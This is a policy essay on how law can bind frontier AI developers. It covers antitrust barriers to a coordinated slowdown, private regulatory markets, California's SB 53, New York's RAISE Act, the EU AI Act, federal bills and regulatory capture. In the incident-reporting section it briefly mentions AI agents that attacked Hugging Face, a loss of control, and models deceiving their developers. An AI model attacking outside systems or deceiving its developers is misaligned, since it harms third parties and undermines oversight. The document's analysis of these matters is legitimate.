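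A safety motive does not necessarily excuse such a promise. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings and bridges, much like Smith's argument about a race to the bottom. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a private association could not overrule that decision even if it thought competition was dangerous. The engineers could have asked Congress for an exception.

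In September 2026, four consumers brought a case of this kind against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged harm to paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies reached an agreement, because each company can legally praise the idea and make its own decisions. The new flagship models the companies released in November will not help the plaintiffs' case. But successful plaintiffs can recover three times their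 losses, so even a weak suit may make company lawyers nervous about safety meetings.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

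The two requests are compatible, since a company in a race gains from any rule that also binds its rivals. But they are quite different for the public, because an exemption alone would let a few companies delay products without requiring them to use the delay for safety.

Congress has considered a much narrower exemption. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July, with two sponsors in the House. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), it would help AI companies share information about security threats, including distillation attacks, in which a competitor copies a model by training another on its answers. PolicyRisk (2026) explains that a company could still be sued and would have to prove it acted in good faith and only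 for security. The bill would not protect price-fixing or dividing up a market, and it does not appear to cover an agreement to slow down.

A similar amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June also excluded boycotts. The standards body's three founders could effectively penalise any developer that failed its tests by persuading cloud providers to refuse it service, but because of that exclusion, the developer could sue them for organising a boycott. Congress solved this problem for stockbrokers by writing permission for such refusals into law.

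Companies can probably do a good deal of joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argued that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. For example, a 2004 law limits the damages faced by standards organisations that notify the government of their activities. Companies can also ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for an opinion in advance, but Just Security noted that this often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency. Lawyers were still divided in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

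Public supervision would solve much of the problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix their members' commissions without breaking competition law, because Congress had given the SEC power over those charges. An AI standards body under a federal agency with similar authority could therefore enforce a delay that the companies could not agree to among themselves without legal risk. The founders of the Standards Authority have lost that protection along with federal oversight, so they would find the slowdown power the hardest part of Hassabis's plan to keep.

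### Competing private regulators

A single body that sets the rules for a whole industry can become slow or too friendly with its members. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license several private regulators to achieve them. The law would require each AI developer to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would write detailed rules, inspect the developer and penalise violations. Developers could choose their regulator and switch.

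Hadfield and Clark hoped that competition would make regulators inventive. A regulatory company that found a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour could win clients from one that relied on long questionnaires, and it could pay higher salaries than a government agency can. Elected officials would still decide how much risk was acceptable, which answers part of Smith's objection to rule by unelected companies.

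Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, which would shift the race to the bottom from AI companies to their inspectors. Medical device certification in Europe illustrates this risk. Manufacturers choose and pay a private, government-supervised body to certify their products. One of these bodies, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French company Poly Implant Prothèse for years without discovering that it was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had put the implants into hundreds of thousands of women.

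In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government has to prevent this by checking results and revoking the licence of any regulator that lets its clients miss the targets. That works reasonably well for frequent harms, such as false matches by facial recognition, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator's clients each have a 1% chance of a severe accident per year, and a lenient regulator's clients each have a 5% chance. If each regulator has three clients, the strict one has an 86% chance of having no severe accident in five years, and the lenient one still has a 46% chance. The government would often be unable to tell them apart until after a disaster.

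It could test the regulators directly instead, for example by giving them models with known faults and counting how many of the faults they find. How it pays them also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) and warned against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because developers would adjust to how hard their regulator was looking. They recommended paying regulators by default and withholding payment when a regulator missed something it should have found.

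The most direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this approach with pollution auditors in an experiment on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit regardless of the true level. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

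A government could assign AI regulators in the same way, though this would remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted. Regulators could still compete for licences and for a larger share of assignments. But the United States has only about half a dozen frontier developers, which may not provide enough work to support many regulators, and a regulator with two clients would find it hard to give either one a failing assessment.

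## What minimum do existing laws set for AI developers?

Some of the promises that AI companies once made voluntarily are now legal duties in California and the European Union, and a similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. Experts still disagree about which tests and safeguards would be enough, so all three laws make each large developer write its own safety framework, which then carries legal consequences.

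### How California turns a promise into a duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

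AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only incidents that involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that the model commits without human supervision, or a model that escapes control count. The framework must describe how the developer handles ten matters, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of models it uses only internally.

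The law's most important requirement is that a company comply with its own framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework could expect criticism, but now the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to a materially false statement about compliance, unless the company made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

Large developers also have to:

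- publish a report no later than the release of each new frontier model, summarising the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

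These rules would settle some of the arguments over late and missing safety reports in 2025. An experimental release such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's now counts as deployment if outsiders can use the model, unless the release is mainly meant for developing or evaluating it. Whether a model such as GPT-4.1 is at the frontier depends on the number of operations used to train it, which perhaps only the developer knows.

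The act does not provide for inspectors, so the attorney general will often depend on insiders. Companies may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel.

An earlier, tougher version of the bill, described by the California State Assembly, would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final act does not require them. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept the assessments of internal use out of public view.

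### New York's changes to the same design

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with text modelled on California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and model reports as identical.

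The states differ on incident reporting and supervision. Developers must report incidents to New York within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will be able to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office and the state's attorney general will share enforcement, according to Davis Polk. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million.

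The new office may matter more than the shorter deadline. If companies exploit a vague phrase in the law, a regulator with the power to make rules can tighten it without waiting for the legislature.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market, wherever their developers are based. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models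 that were already on the market.

The act leaves the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they are obeying the act. The safety chapter follows the same pattern as SB 53. Each company writes a framework that includes the level of risk it will accept, and sends the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. The company normally has to involve independent evaluators. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

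OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the act and has to show the Commission by other means that it does. This is a fairly clear example of a mixed floor, since the duties are compulsory but the code for meeting them is optional.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
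| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers using over 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Models presumed or designated to pose systemic risk; no minimum revenue |
| Safety tests | Those in the developer's framework | Those in the developer's framework | Required by law; the code adds detail |
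| Report on each new model | Public | Public | To the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours in emergencies | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

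### One skipped test under three laws

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $2 billion, or about $5.5 million a day. In its framework, it promises to test how much every new model could help with biological weapons and to hold back any that scores above 60. When a rival announces a launch, the developer skips the test, releases its own model and states publicly that it followed the framework. Nobody is hurt, but an employee reports what happened.

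California could treat this as three violations, since the company broke its framework, made a false statement about it and published a report without the required results. The maximum penalty would then be $3 million, which the company earns in about 13 hours. SB 53 gives nobody the power to withdraw the model.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the same conduct would be lawful until the end of 2026. After that, the maximum penalty would be $1 million if a court counted one violation, or $7 million if it counted three and treated the second and third as repeat offences.

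The EU could fine the company up to $60 million, about 11 days of revenue. The Commission could also demand more safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw it. The company would risk these measures even if its framework had never mentioned biological weapons, because the act itself requires developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks.

Suppose that releasing early would bring the company an extra $20 million in profit. California's $1 million penalty would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. The maximum European fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above one in three. The gap between the two penalties is wider for larger companies because the European fine grows with revenue, while $1 million is almost nothing to OpenAI or Google. Those companies may worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits.

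### What the company can still decide for itself

Now suppose the developer runs the test and the model scores 72. Before release, the developer raises the threshold in its framework from 60 to 80. California's SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and to summarise the test results. Outsiders can therefore see what happened, but the developer has not broken its framework. SB 53 requires developers to set thresholds but does not specify what they should be. Ayres and Braithwaite's "enforced self-regulation" would require an official to approve the thresholds, but SB 53 does not.

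A framework can also contain its own exceptions. For example, OpenAI would still be following its framework if it lowered its safeguards after meeting the conditions in its clause about less careful rivals.

Under this design, each specific test a company promises gives it another way to break the law, so lawyers will prefer vague promises that are hard to break, such as testing "as appropriate." A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic, for example, publishes a compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the policy's general promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

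The EU gives companies less discretion. Signatories of the code choose the risks they will accept, but they must justify the choice, and the Commission can decide that their safeguards do not meet the act's requirements. To do so, it would have to show why a threshold of 60 was adequate and one of 80 was not, which is difficult while the science is unsettled.

California's definition of an incident leaves another gap. Legislators narrowed several categories to events that do actual harm, so a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so the attack would not count in that category. It might still count under a provision on models that deceive their developer, but that provision exempts behaviour in a test designed to produce it, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is also a test of deception.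 The European code requires developers to report serious cyberattacks within five days, at least for models within the act's scope.

Both states also use the computing power spent on training to decide which models their laws cover. As developers train models more efficiently, a leading model can fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

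### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, California does not seem to have announced any penalty under SB 53. The first prominent accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that a developer's obligations depend heavily on how it words its own framework.

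The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models during the first year of the European duties. It told companies that had signed the code that it would treat incomplete compliance in that period as good faith, and offered to help them improve. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines, and it does not appear to have announced a fine under these provisions since. Its most visible move against a frontier developer's product was an investigation of xAI's Grok on the social network X, which it opened in January under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

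The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so the developer of a frontier model has no extra time to comply, even if a company building a hiring tool on that model does.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

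American consumer protection law can oblige a company to keep its promises about AI, even though the law does not mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices as well as the unfair ones at issue in the Rite Aid case. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and that it mattered to the consumer's decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

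The FTC has long applied this rule to privacy policies. A company may promise little, but if it promises to keep data private and then shares the data, the FTC can bring a case over the broken promise. The first violation usually leads to an order about future conduct, and a company that breaks the order can owe large fines. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

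This rule is harder to apply to safety frameworks. A chatbot subscriber has probably never read the developer's threshold for biological weapons, so the FTC might struggle to show that the threshold affected the purchase. A prominent claim that a product is safe for children, or that outside experts test every model, would make a stronger case. The rule also doesn't require companies to make promises, and they can withdraw a promise before they break it.

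In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and change how it designs its models. A subpoena is not an accusation, but it lets the FTC compare what the companies have said with internal records that the public cannot see.

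### The Senate bill that one objection stopped

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI. On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act without a recorded vote. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to adopt safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

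Unlike the state laws, Warner's bill would let a public body decide what is safe enough. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws and did not want Congress to legislate hastily. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep pushing. Because the Senate did not vote on the merits, the objection gives little indication of how many senators would support the bill.

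Cruz told the Senate that he was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks in Cruz's committee.

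Some federal proposals would require testing without making it a condition of release. Under another Warner bill, from July, the National Security Agency would have 21 days to test certain models. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that a developer could release a model before the tests were finished.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI backs. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored it in the House. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two committees on 23 July.

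The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the California design. Large developers would write, publish and follow their own frameworks, but a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would publish a summary and a redacted report. The penalty would be up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

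Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This requirement addresses the main weakness of SB 53, because a company could follow its own framework perfectly and still get a bad assessment.

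The verifier's judgement would have limited force. The bill penalises a developer that refuses access or fails to respond to recommendations, but it does not directly penalise one that responds and then declines to follow them. The Commerce Department would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The developer would also choose and pay its verifier, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before researchers assigned auditors to them. However, the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry and lets the government revoke their licences.

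The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would normally last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and orders could be renewed. The company could challenge a final order in court. Anyone who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill covers more incidents than SB 53. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is injured, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Under this rule, OpenAI might have had to report some of the warnings it saw before the attack on Hugging Face. Oddly, the government could raise the bill's computing threshold for coverage, 10^26, but not lower it, even though more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

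### How federal law could displace the states

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can bar states from legislating on particular subjects. Even if it doesn't, courts can set aside a state law that makes it impossible to obey a federal law or obstructs the federal law's purpose. Congress can also set a federal minimum and let states add to it, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators to do. A president alone cannot preempt state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but his order left those laws in force.

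Earlier attempts in Congress to block state AI laws failed. The Senate rejected one by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a broader draft that would have blocked state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called this preemption the draft's biggest controversy.

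The FRONTIER Act has no such time limit. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States could still pass general laws, protect children, regulate those who use AI and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also sue to enforce most of the federal duties.

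It is unclear whether the word "new" would exempt SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which predate the bill. If it did not, California could lose its power to enforce its framework rule up to a year before the federal replacement began, because the ban on state laws has no delayed start and developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they are not among the subjects the bill lists.

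Supporters of the bill want a single set of rules. Scott Peters, a Democrat quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, contrasted its "uniform transparency" standards with a patchwork of fifty states. There are still few state laws on frontier safety, and the main ones closely resemble one another. Critics worry more that a weak national law would be a trap.

### One minimum or several?

California and New York set nearly the same minimum. Illinois legislators have also passed a frontier bill, and Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described the three states as moving towards a "common baseline". He is OpenAI's head of global affairs, and the company has an interest in that outcome, but the similarity between the California and New York laws supports his description. Davis Polk noted that New York can accept federal rules in place of its own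 incident reporting, and California has a similar provision.

Europe's minimum is higher and covers more models. Smith predicted in 2018 that disclosure rules would need to pass only "somewhere that matters". California's SB 53 supports his prediction, because anyone can read a framework that a company publishes to comply with it. The prediction does not extend to rules on conduct, because a developer that finds European safety duties too demanding can release a model in the United States first or keep it out of Europe.

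The American laws mostly require disclosure, though they also require companies to do what they said they would. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists more transparency as the legislature's aim and adds that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". California's law contains almost the same sentence, but neither law makes due care a general duty.

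Requiring developers to keep their promises does not set a common minimum, which matters for Smith's argument. Two competing developers could each cut their safety testing from six months to three, as in Bores's example, and still obey both state laws if they rewrote their frameworks first.

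## Does the argument mainly serve the companies that make it?

Developers can easily accept a law that lets them rewrite their own frameworks, and some critics suspect that companies ask for regulation because they expect laws like that. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator or rule comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. George Stigler, whose 1971 article made the theory famous, argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since Congress created it in 1938.

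Critics accuse AI companies of making promises so that legislators don't pass laws, of backing a weak law to block a stronger one, and of wanting a strict law because it would hurt smaller rivals more. These three charges need separate tests because they predict different behaviour. For example, a company that wants to escape regulation should oppose a licensing scheme, while one that wants to shut out start-ups should support it.

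### Promises that keep the law away

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how voluntary restraint can forestall a law. Companies first decide how far to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether to organise a campaign. If they do, the two sides compete to influence the mandatory standard that results. Companies can prevent this by restraining themselves enough that consumers no longer find a campaign worth the trouble.

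In a made-up example, a law would be worth 10 to the public and cost the industry 8. The public must spend 4 to win it, and the industry would spend 2 resisting, so a fight would leave the public 6 better off and the industry 10 worse off. If companies voluntarily do slightly more than 6 worth of good, the law would add less than 4 and no longer justify the campaign. The public ends up slightly better off than after a fight, and the industry pays perhaps 5 instead of 10. Both sides gain because neither pays for a fight, although the industry keeps most of the saving. Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which this happens, so forestalling a law is not always bad for the public.

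The bargain gets worse for the public as campaigning gets harder. If the campaign cost 9, measures worth slightly more than 1 would be enough to prevent the campaign. The people whom AI might harm are numerous, scattered and therefore hard to organise, so a voluntary floor may be very low. If the public overestimates what companies will do, it ends up worse off than if it had campaigned. For example, if measures that seemed worth 6 turn out to be worth 3, the public has given up a gain of 6 for a gain of 3. The same problem arises if companies withdraw their promises once legislators have moved on to other issues.

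Maxwell and colleagues also found evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. They measured the threat by membership in conservation groups, and companies cut their toxic releases when the threat grew.

OpenAI has used voluntary commitments to argue against a law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and undergo outside audits. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter that cited the White House commitments among the federal efforts already under way. A year later, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, PYMNTS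 reported. The code helps companies meet a legal duty, but the federal agreements were voluntary, so companies could have met California's requirements by signing a voluntary agreement.

It is less clear that the White House accord of September 2026 forestalled any regulation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines schemes in which a government offers companies good publicity and modest help for reaching environmental goals. Earlier work had treated such schemes as an inexpensive way to avoid inefficient regulation, but the paper shows that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out anything stronger. The accord could fit this description, since Congress had not passed a frontier safety law and the president preferred to let companies police themselves. If so, the accord did not prevent a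 law, but it may still make a future one harder to pass.

"Ethics washing" is the use of ethical language to avoid binding duties. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, examined the practice in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). He argued that ethics had become the easy option for governments and companies that were unable or unwilling to regulate. He did not reject ethical commitments, but proposed six requirements for taking them seriously:

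- outsiders take part early and regularly;
- someone independent oversees the commitments;
- the organisation explains how it reached its decisions;
- its standards are stable, and it can justify choosing them;
- ethics does not replace fundamental rights;
- the organisation says how its commitments relate to the law, especially where the two conflict.

The accord does poorly on this test, because each company picks its own auditor and owes the public no explanation. Microsoft's 2018 facial recognition principles do better on the last requirement, because Smith published them with a request for legislation.

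### A weak law that blocks a stronger one

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that weak regulation can do as much harm as none. It feared a federal law that would require basic disclosures and stop states from demanding more. Such a law, it said, would make the industry's existing conduct look legitimate and put the country on a "dangerous trajectory of inaction". AI Now wanted bans on the worst uses of AI, proof before release that systems work and do no collateral harm, limits on collecting and reusing personal data, and tougher competition law.

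It had taken a similar position two years earlier in the *Zero Trust AI Governance* framework, written with two other campaign groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Accountable Tech (2023) released the framework on 10 August, the day before a hacker convention was due to host a mass public test of AI models, and called it an antidote to self-regulation. The framework's three principles were to enforce existing laws immediately, to write clear rules that are easy to administer, and to make companies prove at each stage that their systems are not harmful. The framework described a "toxic arms race" among a few large companies, a view close to Smith's. But it proposed a stricter remedy, since companies would have to prove their products safe and could not meet the standard by publishing a plan.

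A weak law is worse than none mainly if it blocks stronger ones. SB 53, California's disclosure law, did not block them. By September 2026 the state's legislators had sent the governor further bills on independent risk assessments and standards for AI auditors. A federal law that barred states from passing such bills would be much closer to what AI Now feared. The FRONTIER Act would restrict states in this way, but it also includes a power to suspend dangerous models, so it would do more than the disclosure-only law that AI Now described.

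Some companies and investors have sought limits on state AI regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state laws on frontier models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, was still arguing for a single national rulebook in November 2026, after the industry had lost on the issue in the Senate and in Connecticut (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

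Smith's argument does little to support these companies' case. Smith calls for a minimum that binds every competitor, and a state that adds stricter rules does not restart a race to the bottom. The usual case for overriding state laws is that complying with fifty of them would be expensive. That concern is reasonable, but it supports a ceiling on regulation, and companies sometimes present it as if it followed from the need for a floor.

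### Rules that burden rivals

Regulation can also help a company by costing its rivals more than it costs the company. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described "raising rivals' costs" as a strategy in 1983. Innes and Sam (2008) listed it among the reasons a company might voluntarily cut pollution, since doing so can encourage regulators to tighten standards for everyone.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied this reasoning to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the idea that Baptists supported Prohibition on moral grounds while bootleggers supported it for profit. He compared some AI executives to the bootleggers because he thought they wanted government protection from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs a fund for new AI companies, said later that year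 that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Hugging Face, GitHub and other open-source organisations warned EU legislators that overly broad duties would favour closed, proprietary models.

These critics have interests too. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) points out that Andreessen Horowitz is a major investor in AI. Its start-ups would be worth more without compliance costs. It also owns part of OpenAI, so it could profit even if the incumbents won. Hugging Face makes money from services built around freely shared models. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which shows how hard it is to sort companies into incumbents and outsiders.

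The charge that the argument serves incumbents is most convincing when applied to licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. Microsoft's proposals that month would have allowed such models to run only in licensed data centres. Microsoft owns many data centres and would presumably have obtained licences for them, so smaller developers might have had to rent from Microsoft or a similar company.

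The charge fits the state laws much less well. SB 53's main duties do not apply to developers with revenue below $500 million. A flat duty does favour larger companies, since a compliance programme that costs $5 million a year takes 1% of revenue at $500 million and 0.05% at $10 billion. Anthropic (2024) wrote that SB 1047 would affect large labs, including Anthropic, while largely exempting smaller developers. Andreessen Horowitz's main worry about SB 53 was that fifty different state regimes would overwhelm start-ups. That would be a serious burden, but the few state frontier laws so far are nearly alike.

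### What companies did when there was a bill

Most large developers did not welcome SB 1047, which is evidence against the claim that they want strict laws to crush their rivals. Google and Meta objected in letters to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. OpenAI argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. It told Wiener that it favoured federal regulation and named three bills in Congress, but those would have supported a government safety institute, research resources and education, and none would have placed a safety duty on OpenAI. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

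Anthropic was more favourable, though not at first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists the changes it requested, which included dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. After legislators accepted many of its requests, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It still objected to some of the state's remaining powers to act before a disaster, arguing that the science was too young for rigid rules. That may well be right, but those powers are also the ones most likely to inconvenience a developer. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

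The companies' records diverged further after that.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal law and the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qualified support after amendments | Endorsed before passage | Prefers federal rules; opposed a 2025 ban on state AI laws |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept other commitments instead | Wants one national standard; backs the FRONTIER Act |
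| Meta | Objected | Called the signed law a positive step | Belongs to a trade group seeking one national rulebook |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Warned of conflicting state rules | Funds campaigns to override state laws |

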